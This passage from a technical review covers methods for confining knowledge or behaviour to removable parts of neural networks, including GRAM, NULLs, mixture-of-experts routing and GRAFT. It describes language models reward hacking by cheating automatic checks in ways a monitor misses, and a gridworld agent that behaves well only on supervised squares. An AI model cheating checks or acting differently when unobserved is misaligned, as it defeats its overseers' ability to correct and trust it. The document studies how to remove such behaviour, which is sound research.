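GRAM's ratio on removed topics was 0.77, close to the 0.78 scored by filtered models that had never seen those topics. The filtered models scored this high because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English. Full removal therefore means matching their score rather than a score of zero. GRAM's ratios are not comparable with SGTM's penalties, because the two groups used different subjects and fitted their conversions differently. Shilov and colleagues fitted theirs to the final losses of models of four sizes.

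The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters. The training data combined 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers with about 40 million tokens on each of four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. It needed only one training run, whereas filtering needed a separate run for each of the five combinations tested. The modules add some computation, but the researchers shortened GRAM's training to compensate, so the ratios already account for the extra computation.

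Roland and colleagues also set mᵢ to values between 0 and 1. As they raised a module's weight, the model's performance on that subject rose steadily, from near its ablated level to about that of an ordinary model, while performance on general text stayed flat. With the virology module fully on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. GRAM's full model had learned the subject well, which makes this a better result than SGTM's for keeping a subject in a known place.

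### A simpler rival, and an odd result at 5 billion parameters

If every label is correct, gradient routing may be unnecessary, because developers can instead train a model on filtered data and add the specialist subjects afterwards. Roland and colleagues did this with LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights that modify a model whose own weights stay frozen. They trained one adapter per subject, each with as many parameters as a GRAM module. In the 800-million-parameter test, this did about as well as GRAM. In a smaller experiment, modules built as LoRA adapters and modules built as small MLPs performed alike when trained in the same way, which suggests that the module's architecture hardly matters.

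GRAM had a clearer advantage when modules for several subjects were active at once. With all four modules active, GRAM's performance on virology held steady, whereas LoRA's performance got worse in every category with all four adapters. GRAM's modules combined better even though training never activated more than one at a time, and Roland and colleagues don't know why.

The researchers then compared GRAM, LoRA and filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training data for larger models. With all three methods, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on general text. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve at virology mostly by learning general language, while large ones gain more from learning virology itself, which a filtered model can't do. In absolute terms, the larger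 models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues note in a summary of the work.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score with the module on was well above the trend. The researchers attribute this to their software, which splits a large batch into pieces and adds up the gradients. They believe that in the smaller runs, this mixed gradients from general text into the modules' updates and weakened what the modules learned about their subjects. To compensate, they had shown the models three or four times as much specialist data. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the mixing but kept the extra data.

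A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Correcting the mixing raised GRAM's ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on removed subjects. The jump therefore probably did not come from scale. The evidence at the largest sizes is also limited, because the researchers trained each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters.

### NULLs: a place for each of six million articles

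A separate module for each subject becomes impractical when there are millions of subjects. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) treats each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a source that someone might later want to remove. Its design, NULLs, has a backbone of 500 shared MLP units in each layer and a pool of 8,000 "sink" units. Each article uses the whole backbone and its own selection of 100 sinks. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks the sinks, so the same title always gives the same selection.

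Text from an article updates all the parameters it uses, including the backbone, because NULLs doesn't mask gradients. The separation comes from differences in interference. Each sink is used for one article in 80, or roughly 75,000 articles, while the backbone is used for all 6 million. A fact that appears in only one article therefore meets fewer conflicting updates in the sinks, and the model learns it there first. Once the sinks predict the fact, little error remains to train the backbone on it, and later updates gradually erase whatever the backbone had learned of it. Facts that recur across many articles accumulate in the backbone.

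Ghosal and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter model on fill-in-the-blank questions. They divided the probability of the correct answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones, so a ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact. To remove an article, they switched from its sinks to those of the most similar other article. The ratio then fell sharply for most facts that appeared only in the removed article and barely changed for facts shared with other articles. Some single-article facts survived, but a model retrained without the article could also answer those questions, presumably by inference. On average, removal closely matched retraining for all three kinds of fact.

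NULLs performed about as well as an ordinary model of the same size on four standard benchmarks, averaging 0.560 against 0.555, and the two recalled single-article facts about equally well. In a smaller experiment on a quarter of Wikipedia, more overlap between articles' sinks made recall worse and slightly increased leakage into the backbone.

NULLs requires someone to decide which article's sinks to switch on for each prompt, and it has no method yet for prompts that draw on several articles. Switching off an article's sinks leaves its information in the weights, so anyone with the model and the article's title could switch them on again. Setting the sinks to zero would be permanent, but Ghosal and colleagues did not test this. Because articles share units, each deletion would also remove on average 1.25 percent of every other article's sinks. Ten deletions would remove about 12 percent,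 and eighty about 63 percent.

NULLs also seems poorly suited to goal-relevant concepts. A concept like "diamond" appears in thousands of articles, so it would end up in the backbone. A designer can define sources more broadly. In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues treated the Harry Potter books as one source, and with the books' sinks off, the model performed like one that had never seen them. But this works for material that appears almost entirely in one source, which is seldom true of a common object.

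### Absorption: what happens when labels are missing

NULLs has a label for every article, but developers who want to confine a subject usually have to find the relevant text with an imperfect classifier. The two-parameter network from the previous section, with output a + b, target 1 and designated parameter a, shows how routing works with imperfect labels. Suppose only half the examples of the concept have labels. Labeled examples update only a, while unlabeled ones update both a and b.

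If the two kinds of example are mixed and the steps are small, b gets the gradient half the time, which has the same effect as the earlier mask weight of 0.5. Training ends at a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, so ablating a leaves a third of the capability. A developer who instead filters out the labeled half trains both parameters on the unlabeled half, and their sum still reaches 1. Filtering therefore leaves all of the capability. More generally, if a fraction p of the examples have labels, ablation leaves

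b = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

which is about 0.09 when 90 percent have labels and 0.47 when 10 percent do.

The order of the examples also matters. If all the labeled ones come first, a reaches 1 alone, no error remains, and the unlabeled examples leave b unchanged. This is the simplest form of absorption, which Cloud and colleagues propose also happens in real networks. In their account, labeled data create useful features in the designated part. Those features then help predict related unlabeled data, which reduces the error, so the rest of the network gets less training signal to learn the same features.

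Real networks differ from this example in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect. The designated part is usually tiny. If there were 31 undesignated parameters for each designated one and half the data were labeled, about 94 percent of the capability would remain after ablation, because unlabeled examples would push all 32 parameters equally. But units in a real network respond unequally, and those that already respond strongly to virology text usually get larger gradients from it, so early differences between units can grow. Only experiments can show which of these factors matters more.

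The most detailed measurements come from Shilov and colleagues, who trained SGTM models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled and measured leakage, the share of the unlabeled data's effect that ended up outside the designated parameters. They calculated it by finding how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match the ablated model's loss on Spanish, then dividing that number by the number of unlabeled Spanish tokens. In one case, the ablated model had seen 144 million unlabeled tokens but performed as if it had learned from 965,000, a leakage of 0.007. For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition.

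In a model with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish data unlabeled. It was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. This is far less than the 31-to-1 calculation would suggest, even though the designated block had only one MLP unit in 32. But the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. A model learns the most from the first tokens it sees in a new language, so a leakage of 0.01 can leave it with more than 1 percent of the ability.

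Two features of the test probably make SGTM look more effective than it is. Spanish and English share few words, so they are easier to separate than biology and medicine. The researchers also calculated leakage without the correction for unreasonably low word probabilities that they used elsewhere, so some of the measured removal may be superficial.

Shilov and colleagues also tested for absorption directly. They gave a trained SGTM model new Spanish and English stories without masks, and measured the size of the gradients relative to the size of the parameters they would change. Spanish stories produced gradients mainly in the designated parameters, and English stories mainly in the others. But the undesignated parameters got gradients of similar size from both languages, which doesn't fit the theory well. They suggest that the direction of these gradients may matter more than their size.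 Because the model had been trained with perfect labels, the test shows that gradients from related data go mainly to a block that has already formed, but not that a block forms just as well when many labels are missing from the start.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on more realistic subjects, removing half the labels from the training data of a model with 400 million parameters. Unlabeled batches ran through the core and all four modules and updated all of them. When all the modules were then turned off, GRAM's compute ratio on the specialist subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabeled data as general text. GRAM did only slightly worse than filtering on general text, with a ratio of 0.96 against 0.99.

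This is probably the strongest evidence for absorption on realistic subjects, but the researchers had to change the design to get it. They shrank each module from about 10 percent of the size of an ordinary MLP to 1.25 percent, and made the core slightly smaller. They also tested only the core, without any modules, so the result doesn't show how well such small modules had learned their subjects.

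GRAM's ordinary settings offer some indirect support. When p_as is 0.5, half of the virology batches update the core, just as half of the examples update b in the two-parameter network. Yet at that setting, the core alone performed about as poorly on the specialist subjects as a filtered model. A reinforcement learning method called GRAFT relies on a similar effect, but the evidence there is weaker.

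### Limits of the evidence

Most of these results measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a proxy for what it can do. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities, so a high loss on biology articles doesn't prove that a larger model couldn't help with a dangerous experiment. They also expect that the ablated model could use the missing information if a user put it in the prompt.

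Another weakness is that the tests with missing labels removed them at random, so the labeled half was a fair sample of the whole, which is the easiest case for absorption. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual or disguised text, which may use few of the features that the labeled examples created. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment did have natural label errors, but they couldn't measure leakage there because they didn't know which articles the classifier had missed. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

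The hardest problem is that subjects overlap. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may necessarily damage others that depend on it. They hope routing can make this trade-off less severe, since it can target a narrower set of capabilities than a filter can. The same problem would arise for a goal-relevant concept. An agent that seeks diamonds may use its concept of a diamond to recognize them, to plan a route and to predict what other agents will do. If training confined that concept to one block, ablating the block would remove the concept the goal refers to and damage all of those skills.

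## Routing unwanted behavior in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A system trained this way can come to pursue something, unlike a model that only predicts text. It may pursue the wrong thing, because a reward is seldom an exact measure of what the designers want. Experiments that use gradient routing to confine the unwanted part of this learning are the closest anyone has come to localizing a goal.

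### An agent that can tell when someone is watching

Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a grid of 25 squares, with a diamond and a ghost placed at random on different squares. An episode ended when the agent reached either object or had taken 32 steps. The researchers wanted the agent to go to the diamond and not the ghost, but they limited the information available for training. In each episode, each object's square had a fixed chance of being supervised. If the agent ended on a supervised square, the episode was labeled "diamond" or "ghost." If it reached an object on an unsupervised square, the training process recorded only that it had reached one of the two.

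The agent's input showed which squares were supervised, so it could learn to behave well only on those squares. No reward function can specify the desired behavior under these conditions, because a reward cannot depend on an unavailable label.

The agent's network contains two smaller networks, or experts, and a gate that mixes their outputs. If s is the state of the grid, D(s) and G(s) are the outputs of the diamond and ghost experts, and g(s) is the gate's value between 0 and 1, the mixture is

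g(s)·D(s) + (1 − g(s))·G(s)

A final layer turns this into probabilities for the four possible moves.

During training, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching either object, including the ghost. Alex Turner, who supervised the work, explained in a talk on the results of Cloud and colleagues that a penalty can give a model an incentive to keep a capability without showing it. The researchers therefore let the behavior develop and controlled where it developed. On a labeled episode, they blocked the gradient to the expert for the other object, and an extra loss term pushed the gate toward the matching expert. Unlabeled episodes updated everything as usual. After training, the researchers fixed the gate at 1, which removed the ghost expert.

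The researchers compared this agent with two others, each with a single expert and no gate. Naive training gave −1 for reaching a labeled ghost and +1 for reaching a diamond or an unlabeled ghost. Filtering used the same rewards but discarded every episode that ended on an unsupervised square. They scored all the agents on their true performance, which was +1 for a diamond and −1 for a ghost, with a small discount for each step.

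With supervision on 1 percent of the objects' squares, the routed agent outperformed both alternatives. At 5 percent, it did about as well as they did at 30 percent. The learning curves at 10 percent help explain the difference. The naive agent learned to go to the ghost whenever the ghost was unsupervised and closer than the diamond, which is roughly the best strategy for its reward. Filtering never produced an agent that reliably took the shortest path to the diamond, however long it trained. The agent's route determined which episodes stayed in the training data, so the remaining episodes were a biased sample.

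The researchers also tried an unrealistic form of filtering that used a random 10 percent of all episodes, with the outcome of each one known. This agent needed three to four times as many training steps to catch up with the routed agent, but it eventually scored about 0.2 higher. The routed agent almost never headed for the ghost for its own sake, but it walked over the ghost when it lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Removing the ghost expert stopped the agent from seeking ghosts but did not make it avoid them, which training had never taught it to do.

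The separation also needed both the routing and the gate. Without routing, the experts did not specialize reliably. When routing was kept but the gate was fixed at one half, they began to specialize, but on average the specialization faded as training continued. This is a bad sign for stability, because the routing was still being applied.

### GRAFT: using a monitor to choose where learning happens

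The gridworld network had only about 273,000 parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models with up to 32 billion parameters. The goal is to remove reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

Developers can look for reward hacking with a monitor, which is a program or second model that reads each trajectory (the full record of one attempt at a task) and flags the suspicious ones. If developers penalize flagged trajectories but the monitor consistently misses some forms of cheating, the model can learn to use those forms, and the monitor then flags nothing while the cheating continues.

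Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning, or GRAFT, leaves the reward alone and uses the flags to decide which parameters learn. It works as follows:

1. The developer freezes a trained language model and adds two small sets of new units, called adapters, to every MLP. One is the retained adapter, and the other is the removable adapter, which holds the designated parameters.
2. The model attempts tasks with both adapters on, and the monitor flags some of the trajectories.
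3. Unflagged trajectories update both adapters. Flagged trajectories update only the removable adapter, with twice the usual gradient.
4. Deployment-configuration updates run alongside this training. With the removable adapter off, the model practices in a separate environment that offers no opportunity to cheat, and only the retained adapter learns.
5. After training, the developer deletes the removable adapter.

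During training, an MLP with input x outputs MLP(x) + R(x) + F(x), where R is the retained adapter and F is the removable one. Both adapters contribute zero at first. Together they increased the size of the 8-billion-parameter model by about 0.7 percent.

Step 3 doubles the gradient so that the monitor does not act as a hidden penalty. If a flagged trajectory updated only one adapter at normal strength, the model would learn flagged behavior about half as fast as unflagged behavior, which would again favor the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses. Adam would largely cancel the doubling, for the reasons given in the section on gradient routing, so Ward and colleagues changed the optimizer to set its step size from the pre-routing gradients.

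They also had to change how training compares trajectories. Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, has the model try the same prompt several times and calculates how far each reward lies above or below the group's average. Suppose two flagged attempts both earn 1, while two unflagged attempts earn 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the unflagged attempts score +0.25 and −0.75. The retained adapter learns only from those two, so it would mostly learn what to avoid. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average. The average of the other two is 0.5, and their scores become +0.5 and −0.5. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't affect the point.)

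### Results on models of three sizes

In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code. An automatic check set the reward, and the model could cheat this check in several ways. The monitor flagged every instance of one kind of cheating and none of the others. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7 percent of its attempts.

A penalty on flagged attempts eliminated the kind of cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model then cheated in a way the monitor missed about 26 percent of the time. With GRAFT, the full model cheated on up to 38 percent of attempts, all of a kind the monitor could flag. Once the researchers deleted the removable adapter, cheating of all kinds fell to 1.6 percent. The model also solved more puzzles honestly than before training. Ward and colleagues report a gain of about 16 percentage points in their main text, but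 the gain is 19 points based on the figures in an appendix (79.2 percent, up from 60.2).

Routing was responsible for most of the drop in cheating. When every trajectory updated both adapters and the researchers then deleted one, the model solved about as many puzzles but still cheated on roughly 22 percent of attempts. GRAFT's advantage over other methods depended more on the task. One alternative, inoculation prompting, asks for or permits the unwanted behavior during training and drops that instruction afterwards. It did worse than GRAFT in the main test but equally well when only half of the prompts allowed cheating.

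The second set of tests used SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, on six toy tasks such as sorting numbers and answering simple questions. In each task, the reward also favored an unwanted behavior, and the monitor recognized only some forms of it. Models trained with penalties or filtering again used the undetected forms almost exclusively. GRAFT reduced the total amount of unwanted behavior more than any other method tested, though it often improved the intended skill less than penalties did. The researchers then made the monitor miss more instances of the forms it could recognize, until it flagged only one in ten. GRAFT still produced less unwanted behavior than penalties did at every detection rate tested.

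These toy tests are a less pure case of routing. The researchers couldn't find good separate environments for the deployment-configuration updates, so they used the same tasks and penalized flagged answers during those updates, which made up a fifth of the training samples. The monitor therefore influenced the reward, though much less than in ordinary penalty training.

The largest test used Qwen3-32B and involved no reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which contained cheating. A random fifth of the cheating attempts were labeled, and the rest were mixed in with the honest attempts. The researchers then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without an instruction to cheat.

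When instructed to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of the tasks. The untrained model and a model trained only on the honest attempts each cheated on about 30 percent, and GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80 percent. Without the instruction, most methods kept the cheating rate below about 5 percent, including GRAFT without routing, which solved more tasks than GRAFT did.

The researchers trained only one model per method, and zero cases in 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. They point out that developers may not want a model that ignores an explicit instruction, even one to cheat.

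### Why unflagged cheating disappears too

GRAFT shields the retained adapter only from flagged trajectories. Undetected cheating earns a high reward and updates both adapters, so the retained adapter should learn some cheating. Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for why it learned so little.

**Preempted exploration.** A model that already earns high rewards from detectable cheating has little to gain from other kinds, so it rarely tries them and has few chances to learn them. This explanation fits the arithmetic puzzles, where undetected kinds never took hold. But it can't explain the fine-tuning results, because their training data were fixed in advance. It also doesn't fit the toy tasks where the model kept producing undetected forms throughout training.

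**Inoculation.** Training changes a model less when it already assigns the training example a high probability. Suppose the model must choose between an honest answer and a cheating one, and the training example contains the cheating one. The gradient on the model's preference is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability it gives to cheating. If the removable adapter has raised p from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient is one-ninth as large, and the retained adapter learns correspondingly less.

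Ward and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation in the fine-tuning experiment. They trained the removable adapter on labeled cheating, froze it, and then trained the retained adapter on the remaining data. GRAFT did better than this two-stage method, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain GRAFT's results. An adapter that keeps learning could still inoculate more effectively than a frozen one.

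Undetected examples may strengthen features that the removable adapter already has instead of creating new ones in the retained adapter. This effect, called absorption, was proposed for pretraining, where Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish text produced gradients mainly in the designated parameters. Ward and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in exploratory experiments on toy tasks, which they did not report in detail. They found that gradient sizes did not differ clearly between the adapters, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

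The difference may come from the frozen model. Shilov and colleagues trained their network from scratch, so its knowledge of Spanish had to form somewhere in the network during training. GRAFT starts from a model that can already cheat, so each adapter may only need to make existing behavior more likely, without learning many new features. Gradient size is also a crude measure, because two gradients of equal size can push an adapter in opposite directions.

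If absorption is the right explanation, the removable adapter holds what the model learned from undetected cheating. If preempted exploration is the right one, the model never learned the undetected kinds of cheating, so there was nothing to localize, and it might well discover them if training continued without the adapter.

Inoculation could reduce cheating more than localization alone explains. When told to cheat, the fine-tuned model did so less often than a model trained only on honest attempts. A simple calculation suggests a possible cause. Suppose each adapter adds a number to the model's overall inclination to cheat. About 44 percent of the unlabeled examples contained cheating, but the labeled examples, with their doubled gradients, would pull the full model up to a rate of 50 percent. The unlabeled examples would then push both adapters back down. The labeled examples would more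 than offset this push in the removable adapter, but nothing comparable would offset it in the retained adapter, which would gradually learn to reduce cheating.

Deleting the removable adapter would leave that opposition in the rest of the model, like the negative value of b in the earlier two-parameter example. If this happened in the real model, the rate of zero overstates how well training localized the cheating.

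### Where the method fails

Honest trajectories also update both adapters, so the removable adapter may learn part of the intended skill, which is then lost when that adapter is deleted. Ward and colleagues suggest this as one reason GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than penalty training. They also tested the 8-billion-parameter model on five variants of other coding tasks whose format differed more from the training format. In four of them, the full model showed almost no extra cheating, but deleting the adapter still lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points.

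Deployment-configuration updates can limit this loss, and some tasks need them. Without these updates, performance on the intended task fell to almost zero in two of the six toy tasks and below the untrained model's level in another. On the arithmetic puzzles, omitting them made no significant difference, though Ward and colleagues suspect it would after longer training.

In a harder version of the sorting task, the model could not easily tell which prompts rewarded cheating, so it attempted to cheat on all of them. This left no honest answers for training to reinforce. Routing could not help because it only changes which parts of the network learn from the answers the model tries. A penalty did slightly better than routing on this task.

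The removable adapter can also learn too narrow a version of the unwanted behavior. In the toy addition task, the researchers swapped the forms that the monitor could detect with those it missed, and the deployed model then cheated about 60 percent of the time. GRAFT remained mostly successful after a similar swap in two other tasks. Whether labeling one form of a behavior leads the adapter to learn the others seems to depend on the forms, and developers usually won't know in advance which ones their monitor misses.

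### A tendency or a goal concept?

Cloud and colleagues distinguish between capabilities and dispositions. A capability is the processing that a behavior requires, such as recognizing a diamond and finding the shortest path to it. A disposition is the further processing that determines whether the system performs the behavior. A network could compute paths to both the diamond and the ghost, and a disposition would select one of them. By these definitions, a goal-relevant concept is part of a capability, because the agent can't pursue diamonds without some way to tell them from other things.

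The evidence suggests that GRAFT's removable adapter holds a tendency to cheat. The original model's weights are frozen, so they keep whatever it had already learned about tests, scores and cheating. Deleting both adapters would recover the original model. Before this training, Qwen3-32B cheated on about 30 percent of tasks when instructed to, so it had clearly learned something about cheating. The removable adapter therefore can't be the only place that holds the concept of cheating, and it may do little more than make the model act on that concept.

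The best argument for the other reading comes from tests on unfamiliar tasks. Ward and colleagues gave the model trained on arithmetic puzzles two other sets of coding problems:

| Cheating rate | HumanEval problems | LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT, removable adapter deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% |

On the LeetCode problems, the model mostly cheated in a way the arithmetic puzzles had not allowed. A fixed habit would not transfer like this, so the adapter may have learned something more abstract, such as a representation of passing the check as opposed to solving the problem. Such a representation would count as a goal-relevant concept if the model's choices depend on it.

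But the transfer was limited. Results varied widely between training runs, and the new problems used almost the same format as the puzzles. In the four less familiar formats mentioned above, cheating stayed within about two percentage points of the original rate. A concept that determined what the model pursued should affect cheating in those formats too. The retained adapter had also practiced on an honest version of the LeetCode problems during its deployment-configuration updates, which makes the LeetCode result after deletion less impressive.

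The gridworld provides better evidence for a localized concept. Its network started from random parameters, so the agent had no earlier concept of a diamond. With the ghost expert removed, the agent still found diamonds, using only the diamond expert and the final layer to choose its moves. Those parts must therefore contain some representation that separates diamonds from ghosts, and what the agent pursues depends on it.

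The experiment did not test whether the ghost expert, which saw the same grid, also held a copy of the concept. Removing that expert shows that the agent doesn't need such a copy, but one may still have existed.

Several measurements could separate the two readings:

| Measurement | Expected if the part holds a tendency | Expected if the part holds the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the part and probe the rest of the network for the concept | The probe works about as well as before | The probe does no better than on a network that never learned the concept |
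| Delete the part and ask the model to recognize the behavior in someone else's work | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Turn the part on in unfamiliar task formats | The behavior appears mainly in formats close to training | The behavior appears in many formats, in different forms |
| Alter only the concept's representation inside the part | The system keeps pursuing the same thing | The system pursues something else |

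The last measurement is the most direct, and the gridworld would be a good place to try it. A researcher could train a probe to find the direction in the diamond expert that encodes the diamond's position, then run the agent on two grids that differ only in where the diamond is and copy the activation along that direction from one run into the other. If the agent walked to the copied position, its pursuit would depend on that representation. The researcher would need to copy only that direction, because copying the expert's entire output would also carry over the chosen move under either reading. The same test could then be repeated on the ghost expert while both experts were still active.

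What a developer can safely do after deletion also depends on whether the deleted part held a capability or a disposition. Cloud and colleagues expect capabilities to be hard to separate, since the skills of a security researcher and a criminal hacker overlap. But if a developer removed a capability, further training on the remaining representation should be safe. They expect dispositions to be easier to localize, even when the underlying skills overlap, but further training could then bring the disposition back. The remaining part may also have to handle situations that the deleted part used to control.

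GRAFT's deployment-configuration updates help with unfamiliar situations because they train the retained adapter alone. They protect less against relearning because the frozen model still has the skills needed to cheat. Ward and colleagues did not test relearning, so it is unclear how quickly the deployed model would start cheating again if training rewarded cheating.

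## Architectures built from separate modules

Gradient routing controls which parameters an example can change. A designer can also divide a network into modules that can be turned on or off separately, and send different inputs through different modules. GRAM and NULLs both use modules. This division helps with localization only if people know which module holds which concept. To assign concepts to modules, designers have used labels on the data, a router trained with the rest of the model, or an extra term in the loss. They have also built networks in which each unit has its own named concept.

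### Experts assigned by label

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, replaced every MLP in a language model with eight parallel MLPs, called experts. Each expert served one source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments or Amazon reviews. During training, a document's label selects its expert. If h is the hidden state that enters the layer and d is the label, the output is simply

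output = E_d(h)

where E_d is the expert for source d. Every token in the document passes through that expert, and the other seven neither run nor learn. The attention layers remain shared and learn from all eight sources.

The sentence "The ring held a diamond" would train the review expert if it came from an Amazon review, or the legal expert if it came from a court opinion about a theft. A person therefore knows in advance which expert learns from which source, but no expert is dedicated to the concept of a diamond.

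The model can also run without a label by estimating which sources a text resembles and mixing the experts' predictions accordingly. The table shows average perplexity on text from the eight training sources, where lower is better. The columns give the size of the network that a token passes through when one expert is active. All models trained for about 48 hours, with the same number of processors for each size.

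| Training | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 20.6 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary model, equal data from each source | 19.9 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Same, with the source named in the input | 19.2 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| DEMix, one expert | 18.4 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| DEMix, mixed experts | 17.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 13.4 |

DEMix clearly helped the smallest model, but the advantage shrank as models grew. At 1.3 billion parameters, DEMix with one expert did slightly worse than an ordinary model given the source's name in its input. The main drawback was memory use, since the largest DEMix model had 7 billion parameters in total. Mixing experts improved predictions even when the right label was available, which suggests that what other experts have learned helps predict text from a given source.

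DEMix handles missing labels poorly because only one expert runs on each example during training. In the two-parameter network from earlier, a can stand for the specialist expert and b for the general expert, with a target of 1. With half the examples labeled, gradient routing left b at 1/3 because a and b both contributed to the output on unlabeled examples. In a DEMix layer, the output on labeled examples is a. If the developer sends unlabeled examples to the general expert, the output on those is b. Each parameter then has to reach 1 alone, so b ends at 1 even if only a few examples lack labels. Deleting a leaves the whole capability in b, as filtering would.

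The experts also share no MLP, so each must learn everything an MLP contributes using only data from its own source. Gururangan and colleagues assumed that every source had enough data for this, and their smallest had 700 million words. There is usually much less text about a dangerous subject. With the data from the 800-million-parameter GRAM test, a separate virology expert would have trained on 1/400 as much text as a general one.

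GRAM's core, which runs on every input, addresses both problems. Roland and colleagues took the idea of domain-specific modules partly from DEMix. The position of the shared part may also matter. In preliminary tests, Gururangan and colleagues alternated layers of experts with ordinary shared layers, and predictions got worse, especially for sources with the most distinctive vocabulary. GRAM avoids this alternation because its core is in the same layers as its modules.

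### Experts chosen by a learned router

Most mixture-of-experts language models use no labels. Each layer has a router, a small set of weights that turns a token's hidden state into one score per expert. Only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = Σ rᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h)

The sum runs over the chosen experts, and the weights rᵢ(h) come from their scores. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. Softmax, a common formula, turns the two highest scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two experts are not used.

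The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. If the word "diamond" in the example sentence is one token, it passes through 384 of the model's 6,144 experts, while "ring" may pass through a different set. Training adjusts the experts together with the router that chooses among them, so nobody knows in advance which experts will process the word "diamond".

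Researchers can look for the relevant experts after training. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used the fact that a model often answers a question correctly in some languages but not in others. They asked two models the same factual questions in up to 42 languages and, for each question, looked for experts that the router used more heavily when the model answered correctly. They excluded the first and last few layers and any expert that was highly active on many different questions.

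They then switched off the experts they had found, about 20 out of 6,000 per question, and let other experts take their place. In over 40 percent of cases, the models no longer answered correctly, so a model's knowledge of a fact can depend on a very small share of its experts. But in the remaining cases the models still answered correctly, and Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that these models store knowledge redundantly and in widely dispersed places. The method also works only for facts that a model knows in some languages and not others. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that such knowledge is unusually brittle, which makes it easier to isolate. A model's knowledge of diamonds is probably much sturdier and therefore harder to isolate.

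The wider evidence on specialization is also mixed. Bandarkar and colleagues cite several studies in which experts specialized by function or meaning, and one by Fayyaz and colleagues (2026) that changed a model's behavior by switching off individual experts. They also cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who claim that sparse use of experts spreads knowledge out even more. Both could be true, because an expert may respond mainly to legal text even if any particular legal fact depends on dozens of experts.

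### Why balanced use is not specialization

A router may send most tokens to a few experts, so developers often add a loss that spreads the work evenly. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Routing in Gradient Space* that an even spread doesn't show what each expert does. Suppose two experts share two tasks with 100 examples each. A router that chooses between them at random will send each expert about 100 examples, split about evenly between the tasks, so neither expert will have specialized.

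Li and colleagues measure an expert's specialization by its purity. To calculate purity, they add up the sizes of the gradients the expert receives from each task, then take the largest task's share of the total. If all gradients are the same size, purity is 0.5 with the coin-flipping router and 1 with a router that gives each task its own expert.

The researchers trained models on five mixtures of text-classification tasks. The usual balancing losses made the experts' workloads more even but left purity close to that of a router trained on the task loss alone. Their own method rewards the router for grouping examples whose gradients agree. With a small constant left out, the reward is

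Σₖ ‖Σₘ pₘₖ gₘ‖² / dₖ

where gₘ is the gradient from a small group of examples m, pₘₖ is the share of that group that goes to expert k, and dₖ is the expert's total share. The squared length is large when the gradients point the same way and small when they cancel out. Dividing by dₖ keeps the reward from favoring an expert just because it gets more examples.

In one of their illustrations, there are three gradients of length 1. The first two agree closely, with a dot product of 0.9, and the third has a dot product of 0.2 with each of them. Putting the first two in one expert and the third in another gives

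(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 + 1 = 2.9

while any other pairing gives 2.2.

With frozen language models and small trainable experts, this method had the highest purity of the seven methods tested and raised accuracy by 1.10 percentage points over ordinary routing. The experiments used small classification tasks, so they don't show that the method would organize a model during pretraining. The method also doesn't name the experts. The router groups whatever has similar gradients, so it may combine several tasks or split what a person would consider one concept.

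### Whether the router keeps its assignments

Even a well-specialized expert is an unreliable place to find a concept if the router soon sends the relevant tokens to other experts. In *Grouter*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the same inputs through successive checkpoints and measured how many tokens kept exactly the same set of experts. Assignments changed considerably even after extensive training.

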